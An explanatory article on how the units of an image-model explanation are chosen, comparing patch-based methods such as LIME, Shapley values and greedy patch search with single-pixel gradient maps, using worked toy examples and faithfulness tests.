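# Patches or single pixels: choosing the units in which an image model is explained

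## Why does an explanation of an image model need units that people understand?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.95 for "dog" and 0.02 for "wolf". Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large collection of labelled pictures, but the trained network gives no reasons for its predictions. Researchers have therefore developed methods to explain them afterwards. Many of these methods produce an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the picture contributed to the prediction, usually shown as colours over the picture. In *RISE*, for example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) explained why a widely used network found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The high scores for "cow" lay on the one black sheep, and the researchers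 suspected that the training pictures had contained few black sheep.

The units of an explanation are the parts that get scores, and someone has to choose them. A digital picture comes divided only into pixels, each a triple of numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to one explanation package, points out that even a thumbnail of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers. Working out what each number contributes soon takes too much computing time. The guide sees a bigger difficulty in the fact that people think and talk about pictures in terms of shapes, areas and objects.

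Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. The variables in the explanation may therefore have to differ from the features that the model uses. Their examples used at most ten patches for a picture, and at most six words for a text in one experiment with crowd workers and ten in another. They add that the limit depends on the audience, since a specialist may cope with a small probabilistic network while a layperson wants a few weighted items.

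One reply is that people view an attribution as a picture, not as a list of numbers. The map of the black sheep gave every pixel its own score, yet a viewer can take it in at a glance. Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* that images and texts can stay legible despite their size, whereas a table with many columns soon becomes impossible to plot. But to understand the sheep map, the viewer has to group many scored pixels into one animal. This is easy when the high scores fall together on an object and much harder when they scatter. Even in the easy case, the viewer supplies the sheep as a unit, and that unit has no score of its own.

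### Tables, text and images

How much translation an explanation needs depends on the kind of data. A bank's table of loan applicants has columns such as age, income and debt. People can understand a negative score on "debt" because the column meant something to them before any model used it. Pixel values have no such familiar meaning, and neither do word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. According to Sokol and Flach, images and text need translation before a person can follow an explanation, while tables may not.

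Text is easier to divide into understandable units than an image is. A model may compute with embeddings, but spaces already separate the text into words. A program can also delete a word, and the classifier will still accept the remaining text.

Using words as the units is still a choice, because language models receive tokens, which are often fragments of words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes this problem in clinical notes, where a nurse reads the blood pressure 68/40 as one item but a model often receives it as several tokens. The models in that study split text in three incompatible ways, so Delaunay scored whole words instead. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, the right unit for a large language model may be a fragment, a token, a longer span or an entire document.

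A photograph has no equivalent of the spaces between words. Neighbouring pixels shade into one another, and the file does not record the edge of a dog's ear, even though a person can see it. A person or an algorithm must therefore divide the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels, which is called segmentation. When an algorithm groups the pixels by similar colour, the patches are called superpixels. A program cannot simply delete a patch, because image classifiers require a value for every pixel. It has to paint something over the patch, and that fill can itself affect the prediction.

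Patches may work better than words as units of explanation, though someone has to draw them first. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a paper mainly about language models, argues this with the example of a patch that covers a dog's ear. The patch might matter for its shape, its colour, its texture or because it shows an ear, and these readings are few and closely related. A single token can take part in many unrelated ideas at once, so a high score on it doesn't show which idea was responsible.

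Sokol and Flach qualify their own contrast, since tables are not always as ready for use as the loan example suggests. Suppose a model rates foods, and one column gives grams of sugar per 100 grams. A shopper thinks of a food with 70 grams as "high in sugar". If the explanation of that food's rating only considers whether the value is exactly 70, it treats a food with no sugar the same as pure sugar. The usual remedy is to divide the scale into ranges, such as below 40, 40 to 80, and above 80, and ask whether another food falls in the same range as the one being explained. The boundaries between ranges then affect the explanation much as the outlines of patches do in a picture.

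### A picture as a list of ones and zeros

Ribeiro and colleagues handled the mismatch between model and reader by describing the same picture in two ways. The classifier $f$ still receives the original input $x$, a vector of $d$ real numbers. The explanation uses a second vector, the interpretable representation $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$, which has a 1 for each patch that is present and a 0 for each patch that is absent. The method doesn't change the classifier or need access to its interior.

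A program might divide a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 224 pixels on each side, into four patches: head, body, grass and sky. Here $d$, the number of colour values, is 150,528, and $d'$, the number of patches, is 4. To convert a picture to a vector, the program marks each patch 1 if it still has its original pixels and 0 if it doesn't. The untouched photograph becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and a copy with the body painted grey becomes (1, 0, 1, 1). To convert a vector back to a picture, the program copies the original pixels into every patch marked 1 and paints every patch marked 0 grey.

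In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write the mapping from the digits back to the image as $x = h_x(x')$. The subscript shows that the mapping belongs to one photograph. Because the mapping stores that photograph's pixels, $h_x(1,1,1,1)$ can return all of them from only four digits. The same digits mean nothing for any other picture. With the segmentation and the fill fixed, converting in either direction gives the same result every time. This is not true of the sugar table, where a 0 means only "some other range", so a program has to draw a value at random.

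Four patches allow $2^4 = 16$ vectors, few enough for a person to look at every altered photograph. If each of the 50,176 pixels were its own unit, there would be $2^{50176}$. The explanation itself is then a simple function of the vector, a surrogate model $g$ that imitates the classifier near this one picture. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share one form for it:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d'} \phi_i z'_i$$

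Here $z'$ is any vector of ones and zeros, $\phi_0$ is the output with every patch removed, and $\phi_i$ is the score of patch $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, finds the scores by fitting $g$ to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies. In an invented example, $\phi_0$ is 0.05 and the scores are 0.60 for the head, 0.20 for the body, 0.10 for the grass and 0 for the sky. Eight of the sixteen copies might then compare as follows.

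| Head, body, grass, sky | Classifier's probability of "dog" | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

### The units fix the question

The score of 0.60 measures how much the probability of "dog" depends on whether the head is visible or grey. If someone had cut the same photograph into a left and a right half, the scores would measure the effect of each half, and the head's score could not be computed from them. Sokol and Flach's central claim is that the interpretable representation defines the question that an explanation answers. In their view, it also governs how complicated the explanation looks and which kinds of explanation are possible. Telnoff, Boros and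 colleagues (2026) argue in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that a new segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself", because the segmentation determines what each entry in the vector stands for and how many entries there are.

Patches, however they are chosen, cannot explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so hiding one patch leaves it intact everywhere else. A surrogate would still return a score for each patch, but none of the scores could show that the label depends on the sepia tone.

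Sokol and Flach complain that researchers seldom examine their choice of units, even though explanations depend heavily on it. Researchers tend to take the representation as given or borrow it from earlier work, so the versions that came with the first explanation methods still dominate: splitting at spaces for text, ranges with equal shares of the data for tables, and a general-purpose superpixel algorithm for images. Sokol and Flach attribute this to the need to explain thousands of predictions automatically, which requires components that run without a person adjusting them. But a default suits the data it was designed for. Superpixel algorithms were developed for natural photographs, and Telnoff and colleagues found that they break up the lines of text on scanned invoices and forms.

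*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), which is mainly about the choice of unit, restates the argument and lists the weaknesses of the common choices. A pixel has a precise location but little meaning alone, a superpixel may split one object or merge several, and the edges of a square patch follow a grid unrelated to the picture. The paper instead proposes nested shapes, such as small circles and long thin regions, which can be given the same names in different pictures.

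### Faithfulness and its tests

Readable units are no use if the scores misdescribe the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness does not depend on what people think of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car by the road, a faithful explanation highlights the road, even though it would be marked wrong if compared with a person's outline of the car.

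Ribeiro and colleagues asked for something more modest than complete faithfulness, which they thought often impossible short of a full description of the model. Their standard is local fidelity: the explanation must match how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of the one input. For a surrogate, the usual measure is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f - g)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2},$$

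where the sums run over altered copies of the picture and $\bar f$ is the classifier's average output on them. A value near 1 means that the surrogate tracks the classifier closely, and a value near 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. The eight rows of the dog table give about 0.99. Real values can be far lower: Telnoff and colleagues report averages of 0.22 for one kind of superpixel on scanned documents and 0.56 for boxes drawn around the text. The number of copies varies too, and *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a variant of LIME, uses 2,048 for each image. Because the copies differ from the original only in whole patches, even a perfect $R^2$ leaves open which part of the head mattered.

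The deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in their present form, need no surrogate and use only the ranking of the units. Deletion starts from the original picture and removes the highest-scored units first, recording the classifier's confidence after each step. If the ranking is right, confidence falls early and the area under the curve is small. In the dog example, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, for an area of about 0.24 if the horizontal axis has length 1. Insertion starts from a picture with everything removed and restores the highest-scored units first, so confidence should rise early and the area should be large. In the example, confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, for an area of 0.75.

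The early steps of deletion stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it, with a blank or blurred canvas. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents another scoring method, concludes that deletion favours maps that pick out a few important places sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread their scores and so bring in secondary evidence sooner. The two tests also usually fill in missing pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced removed pixels with a constant colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred picture, because an oval region restored to a plain canvas could be mistaken for a balloon.

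*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines each area as the average height of its curve, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} c(i)$, where $c(i)$ is the value after $i$ of the $d$ units. Unlike the 2018 test, its deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked units first and records how much of the output is lost. Under that formula, the two areas always add up to 1 if both tests use the same fill, so the second test adds information only when the fills differ.

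Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which is 0.51 for the dog. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports this score as "Faithfulness". That name overstates what any single test can show. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three other published faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

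## How are patches scored?

Once the patches and the fill are chosen, scoring methods differ in which patches they hide together and how they turn the classifier's outputs into one number per patch. These differences matter most when patches interact, meaning that the effect of one patch depends on whether another is visible.

Take an invented photograph of a dog with three patches: head, body and background. Let $h$ and $b$ be the digits for the head and the body, 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. Suppose the classifier's probability of "dog" is exactly

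$$f = 0.1 + 0.5h + 0.1b + 0.2hb$$

The classifier's probability is 0.9 when the head and body are both visible, 0.6 with only the head, 0.2 with only the body and 0.1 with neither. The background has no effect. Compared with showing neither, the head alone adds 0.5 and the body alone adds 0.1, but showing both adds 0.8. The extra 0.2 appears only when both are visible, perhaps because the classifier responds to the outline where they meet. It isn't obvious how an explanation with one score per patch should account for this 0.2.

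### Removing one patch at a time

The simplest method hides one patch, records the drop in the classifier's output, then restores the patch before hiding the next. Some versions use a square that slides across the picture. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) contrasts these methods with LIME, which hides a random set of superpixels in each altered copy. Hiding patches one at a time takes little computation, since a picture with 60 patches needs only 61 queries to the classifier, including one for the original.

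In the dog example, hiding the head lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so the head scores 0.7. Hiding the body lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, so the body scores 0.3, and the background scores 0. Each score is an effect that anyone could check, but the scores add up to 1.0, although hiding all three patches lowers the output by only 0.8. This is because 0.2 of the output depends on the head and body both being visible. That joint 0.2 is lost when either patch is hidden, so both scores include it in full. If each patch is instead added alone to a blank picture, the head scores 0.5 and the body scores 0.1, and neither score includes the joint 0.2.

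Removing patches one at a time works less well when one patch can substitute for another. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for an output of 0.9, hiding only one leaves the output at 0.9. Both dogs then score 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

### LIME: a linear fit to random copies

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided relying on single removals by hiding many patches at once, in many combinations. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the published software does this by default:

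1. The program flips a fair coin for each patch and writes down a 1 or a 0. It repeats this until it has 1,000 vectors.
2. It turns each vector into an altered picture, filling the patches marked 0 with their own mean colour.
3. It runs the classifier on every altered picture and stores the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each altered picture a weight, which is larger when fewer patches are missing.
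5. It fits a linear surrogate to the stored probabilities and uses the coefficients as scores.

The software flips a coin for each patch to decide whether it is visible. This differs slightly from the method in the 2016 paper, where the program first drew the number of visible patches at random. Coin flips rarely produce a nearly complete picture. With 60 patches, almost every copy shows between 20 and 40 of them.

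The surrogate $g$ is the one that minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty for complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is the altered picture built from the vector $z'$, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates. In the 2016 paper, the penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if the surrogate uses more than $K$ patches, so at most $K$ patches get a score. Finding the best $K$ patches exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues chose them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted the chosen patches by ordinary least squares. By default, the software instead uses ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge shrinks the scores without setting any to zero, and the explanation looks sparse only because users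 usually display the five highest scores.

The weights come from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and $D$ measures how far the altered picture is from the original. A small width makes the fit depend almost entirely on copies close to the original. By default the software measures the cosine distance between the two vectors, which depends only on the fraction $t$ of patches that are missing. Its weight is $\exp\left(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2 / (2 \times 0.25^2)\right)$, or 0.76 for a copy with a third of its patches missing and 0.24 for one with two thirds missing.

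The dog photograph has only eight possible copies, so a program can use them all. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is

$$g = 0.05 + 0.6h + 0.2b$$

Each score is the average output with the patch visible minus the average output without it. For the head, this is $0.75 - 0.15 = 0.6$. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same rule for LIME with a very wide kernel and many copies. The fit gives half of the joint 0.2 to the head and half to the body, and lowers the constant from 0.1 to 0.05 to compensate. It misses every output by 0.05: it is too low when both or neither are visible, and too high when only one is. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.82, so

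$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.82} \approx 0.976$$

A reader who saw only the scores and this $R^2$ would have little reason to suspect an interaction. A classifier with no joint term, $f = 0.1 + 0.6h + 0.2b$, would get the same three scores.

LIME's default weights change the result because they give more weight to nearly complete copies. Fitting the same eight copies with those weights, again without the ridge penalty, gives about 0.65 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0 for the background. As the kernel narrows further, the head and body scores approach 0.7 and 0.3, the values from removing each patch alone. The kernel width therefore controls how far the joint part is counted twice, and few users who keep the default are likely to consider this.

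*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives a real example, a photograph of an Eskimo dog divided into 11 patches. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 83% on the intact photograph. LIME gave the two most important patches, which were adjacent, scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the higher-scoring patch intact and the rest covered by their mean colours, the probability was already 77%. Restoring the other patch raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of the 30 expected from its score of 0.3. The mean colours may have left some of the dog recognisable, but a sum of separate scores cannot describe patches that largely duplicate each other. Sokol and Flach replaced the linear surrogate with a small decision tree. In the invented example, a tree that checks first for the head and then for the body reproduces all eight outputs exactly, but the explanation has four cases instead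 of three scores.

Interactions among more than two patches distort linear scores further. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies inside one patch, that patch scores 1. When it spans $p$ patches, all of them must be visible for the detector to output 1, and LIME with a wide kernel gives each about $1/2^{p-1}$. Four patches score 0.125 each, or 0.5 in total, although hiding them all changes the output by 1. The drop occurs even if only a sliver of the shape crosses a boundary, so moving a boundary slightly can halve a patch's score without any change to the detector.

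### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the need to choose between starting with a full picture and starting with a blank one. Imagine adding the patches to a blank picture one by one, in every possible order. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in output when it arrives. If $F$ is the set of all $d'$ patches, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the patches in $S$ are visible, then

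$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d' - |S| - 1)!}{d'!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the effect of adding patch $i$ when the patches in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those patches come before patch $i$.

Three patches can be added in six orders. The head adds 0.5 in the three orders where it comes before the body and 0.7 in the three where it comes after, so its value is the average, 0.6. The body adds 0.1 in half of the orders and 0.3 in the other half, so its value is 0.2. The background adds nothing. The values sum to 0.8, the difference between the full and the blank picture, because the head and the body each receive half of the joint part.

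Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by showing that, among surrogates that add up one score per patch, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the surrogate matches the classifier on the original picture. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input scores 0. Consistency means that a patch's score does not fall if the model changes so that the patch contributes at least as much as before, whichever other patches are visible. The result holds for a given segmentation and fill, so it does not help in choosing them.

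LIME can violate local accuracy. The equal-weight fit gives the full dog picture 0.85 instead of 0.9, and the error can be much larger in real cases. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) reports a photograph of a chameleon that the classifier recognised with a probability of 0.99, while LIME's surrogate gave 1.63, which is impossible for a probability.

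Still, splitting the joint part evenly is a convention. Hiding the body lowers the output by either 0.3 or 0.1, depending on which other patches are visible, and never by its Shapley value of 0.2. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a tree hid the dog's body needs the 0.3 from single removal. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing the whole prediction among the patches without counting anything twice.

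Shapley values match the equal-weight linear fit in the dog example only because no more than two patches interact. In Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, each of the $p$ necessary patches has a Shapley value of $1/p$. When $p = 2$, both methods give each patch 0.5, but when $p = 4$, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.25 and gets 0.125 from LIME with a wide kernel.

Computing the values exactly requires the output for every set of patches, which means 2,048 pictures for 11 patches and more than $10^{18}$ for 60. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead obtains them from a regression like LIME's. It drops the penalty and replaces the kernel with

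$$\pi(z') = \frac{d' - 1}{\binom{d'}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d' - |z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible patches. The weight is infinite for the full and the blank picture, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on both. Of the rest, copies with very few or very many visible patches count most. With ten patches, a copy that shows one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that shows five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives nearly blank pictures the least weight.

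With three patches, the six copies between full and blank each have a weight of 1/3. The regression returns $g = 0.1 + 0.6h + 0.2b$, whose coefficients are the Shapley values. This surrogate is exact when the head and body are both visible or both hidden, and 0.1 too high when only one is visible. Its $R^2$ over all eight copies is about 0.951, slightly below the 0.976 of the equal-weight fit, because it has to match the full and blank pictures.

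| Method | Head | Body | Background | What happens to the joint 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one patch to a blank picture | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither score includes it |
| Removing one patch from the full picture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Both scores include all of it |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | Each score includes half |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 | Each score includes about three quarters |
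| Shapley values and Kernel SHAP | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | Each score includes half |

### Why repeated runs disagree

A program can try all eight copies of the dog picture, but with 60 patches it can try only a tiny random sample of the possible copies. Each run draws different copies and fits a slightly different surrogate. Suppose a linear fit typically misses the classifier's output by 0.2. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, each score then has a standard error of about $2 \times 0.2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.013$. A patch that scores 0.4 will stay near the top in every run, but patches whose scores differ by 0.01 will often change places. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

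Experiments show the same pattern. *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's image maps often change with the number of copies and with the random seed, which determines which copies the program draws. In a test described in *S-LIME* (2021), LIME explained one prediction from a table of breast cancer data 100 times. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order changed. According to *BayLIME* (2020), running the classifier takes most of the time needed for an explanation, so the practical way to speed LIME up is to use fewer copies, but this makes the explanations vary more between runs.

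*GLIME* identifies the weights as a further cause of disagreement between runs. In its experiments the segmentation stayed fixed, so only the sampling varied. Two runs with more than 2,000 copies each shared, on average, about 11 of their top 20 patches, an overlap of about 0.4 when the number of shared patches is divided by the number that appear in at least one list. These tests used the straight-line distance between vectors and kept the width at 0.25. With 20 patches, a copy with one missing then has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with ten missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Coin flips produce a copy with at most one missing patch only about twice in 100,000 draws. The squared errors therefore count for almost nothing, so the ridge penalty pushes all the scores towards zero, and chance largely determines their order.

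This explanation doesn't apply to the software's default settings. Under cosine distance, a copy with half its patches missing has a weight of about 0.5, and Garreau and Mardaoui treat the ridge penalty as negligible. Ordinary sampling error remains under either distance.

The most direct remedy is to draw more copies, although *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a fixed random seed or a deterministic way of choosing copies, and adds that for images the segmentation algorithm may also be random. A fixed seed makes the output repeatable but does not reduce the sampling error. Another approach replaces random copies with examples from the training data. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that the resulting explanations are stable but may describe the model badly where training examples are scarce.

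Shi and colleagues removed the randomness by showing the classifier each patch alone, each pair of adjacent patches and each group of three that all touch, with the rest of the picture hidden. On six photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.35–0.74 with LIME to 0.89–0.99, and the running time fell by about half. The gain in $R^2$ is hard to interpret because the two methods fitted different sets of copies. Pictures with at most three visible patches also differ greatly from the original.

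*GLIME* builds LIME's weights into the sampling. LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2 and gives distant copies less weight. One GLIME variant keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width, and weights all copies equally. In theory it approaches the same answer as LIME with far fewer copies. At a width of 0.25, the overlap between runs was 0.95 with 128 copies, but the formula then keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly every copy was the untouched photograph, and repeated runs would agree because the copies contained almost no information about the effect of hiding a patch. At a width of 1, where about a quarter of the patches disappear, the overlap with 128 copies was 0.53. Another variant adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding patches. Its overlap was about 0.87 with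 128 copies at either width, but its scores describe the effect of small changes to a patch, not of removing it.

### Searching for a small set of patches

Some recent methods look for a few patches that together are enough for the prediction, so they don't have to divide the joint part at all. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define two measures for a set of patches $S$ chosen from all patches $U$:

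$$\text{Suff}(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \text{Necc}(S) = 1 - f(x_{U \setminus S})$$

Sufficiency is the output when only the chosen patches are visible, and necessity is how far the output falls when only those patches are hidden. In the dog example, the head alone has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a necessity of 0.8. The head and body together score 0.9 on both measures, which includes the whole joint part.

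The standard procedure is a greedy search. It tries every patch alone, keeps the best, tries each remaining patch together with it, and continues until it has ranked them all. For 64 patches, this means scoring $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ sets, with two classifier calls per set if both sufficiency and necessity are measured.

Greedy search is mathematically justified when returns diminish, meaning that a patch adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions in real networks can break this condition, but maintains that the search still works well. The dog example breaks it, since the body adds 0.1 to a blank picture and 0.3 once the head is visible, but the search still picks the head and then the body. The search would fail on a bicycle classifier that gained 0.6 from two wheels together, nothing from either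 wheel alone and 0.1 from the saddle. It would take the saddle first, and with a limit of two patches it could not then select both wheels.

The number of classifier calls is also a practical problem. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) limits each search step to a small group of promising patches and reports over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of its computation. The reduction was smaller in the 2026 tests by Gu and colleagues. On one version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, PhaseWin reached 85% of the greedy search's insertion area with 44% of its calls.

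Gu and colleagues changed where the search begins. Their main method, TRACE, draws 32 sets of eight patches in each round and measures the sufficiency of each set. It keeps the best seven sets, makes their patches more likely to appear in the next round, and stops after five rounds. Because it scores whole sets, it can find patches that help only in combination. The best set can serve as the explanation or as the start of a greedy ranking. Their other method, CoPAIR, merges the 64 patches into about 16 larger groups, tests single groups and pairs of groups, and starts the ranking from patches in the best group or pair.

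| Network | Search | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 3,390 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
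| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

These figures are for pictures that the networks classified correctly. On a larger version of CLIP, TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the quality of the starting set mattered, since random sets of patches gave slightly lower insertion areas than plain greedy search. The gains are modest, and the deletion area got worse in every row of the table that used a new starting set. This is probably because both starting methods search for patches that are sufficient for the classification, which is also what the insertion test measures.

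The sets that TRACE finds are not unique. Gu and colleagues ran it once to find four patches and once to find eight, then compared the first four from the longer run with the four from the shorter run. On average, the two sets shared only 43% of their patches. A small sufficient set is therefore one of several, and a patch outside it may matter just as much.

The same kind of search works for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models have no fixed list of classes, so *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) uses the probability of each generated token, given the picture, the question and the preceding tokens. It then looks for the set of at most $k$ superpixels that best accounts for the answer.

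Gu and colleagues tested whether a small set of patches could correct wrong answers about which objects a picture contains. Showing each model only the ten patches chosen by TRACE corrected 255 of 270 answers (94%) from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with about 165 calls per picture. A full greedy ranking corrected about 99% for both models but needed more than 4,000 calls. It could also succeed at any point along the ranking, whereas TRACE had a single attempt. Two methods based on heat maps could also succeed at any point, but corrected only between 68% and 73%.

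These corrections don't provide a way to fix a model in use, because someone must supply the right answer before the search can maximise its probability. They show that the picture contained patches from which the model could answer correctly, but not which patches led it to the wrong answer when it was given the whole picture.

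## What do single-pixel explanations show, and what do they miss?

The removal methods described so far can be applied to any list of units, so in principle every pixel could be its own unit. In practice, these methods fail with so many units. Researchers who want a score for every pixel mostly use gradients instead, which measure the effect of changing a pixel slightly rather than hiding it.

### The trouble with removing single pixels

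A 7 by 7 grid divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 cells of 1,024 pixels each. Hiding the cells one at a time takes 50 classifier calls, while doing the same with all 50,176 pixels takes 50,177. Shapley values require far more calls, since even an estimate averages over many orderings of the pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a single ordering takes 10,000 calls even for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

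More computing power would not solve the problem, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Shi and colleagues note that nearby visual features of natural objects are strongly correlated. Suppose a classifier responds to the average brightness of one grid cell. Painting over one of the cell's 1,024 pixels changes that average by at most 0.1% of the brightness range, so every pixel scores close to zero even if the cell as a whole determines the prediction.

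LIME hides many units at once, but when the units are pixels, its random copies of the image hardly differ from one another. If a program flips a fair coin for each pixel, an average of 25,088 pixels stay visible, with a standard deviation of 112. In any one grid cell, the average is 512, with a standard deviation of 16. Every copy therefore shows the same photograph under an even layer of specks, and practically no copy hides the dog's head.

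A linear surrogate with one coefficient per pixel and a constant also needs at least 50,177 copies, because with fewer, many different sets of scores fit equally well. Accurate scores need many more. Suppose the surrogate typically misses the classifier's output by 0.2, as in the earlier example, and an output of 0.9 is divided evenly among the units. With 49 cells, each score is about 0.018, and it takes about 470 copies to reduce the standard error to that size. With single pixels, each score is about 0.000018, and the same relative precision takes about 500 million copies. Even if the typical miss were ten times smaller, single pixels would need about 5 million copies.

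A program needs fewer copies if it assumes, as Lasso does, that only a few pixels matter. If at most $k$ of $d$ pixels have nonzero scores, the number of copies needed grows roughly with $k \log(d/k)$, so a few thousand might be enough for a hundred important pixels. But this assumption fits photographs badly. If a dog's ear covers 800 pixels, nearly all of them probably affect the output a little.

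### The plain gradient

Gradient methods avoid this extra computation by using backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's weights during training. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, applying the chain rule at each step. If it continues to the input, one backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to each of the 150,528 colour values. Unlike LIME, gradient methods need access to the inside of the network.

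Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the resulting map for a class $c$ as

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for the class. Each entry shows how much a tiny change in one colour value would change the score. The program then combines the three values for red, green and blue into one number per pixel.

Pixel maps are fast to compute, and nobody has to decide beforehand where one part of the picture ends and the next begins, so a badly drawn outline cannot distort the scores. They can also mark evidence that fits no sensible patch, such as a hairline crack or a few dozen specks spread over an X-ray.

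But the gradient describes only small changes. In the earlier dog classifier, $f = 0.1 + 0.5h + 0.1b + 0.2hb$, suppose $h$ and $b$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so that $h = 0.5$ means a half-faded head. With both patches fully visible, the gradient is 0.7 for the head and 0.3 for the body, the same as the scores from removing each patch alone. They match because this invented classifier's output changes at a constant rate as one patch fades. The outputs of real networks often level off, so their gradients can differ from the removal scores.

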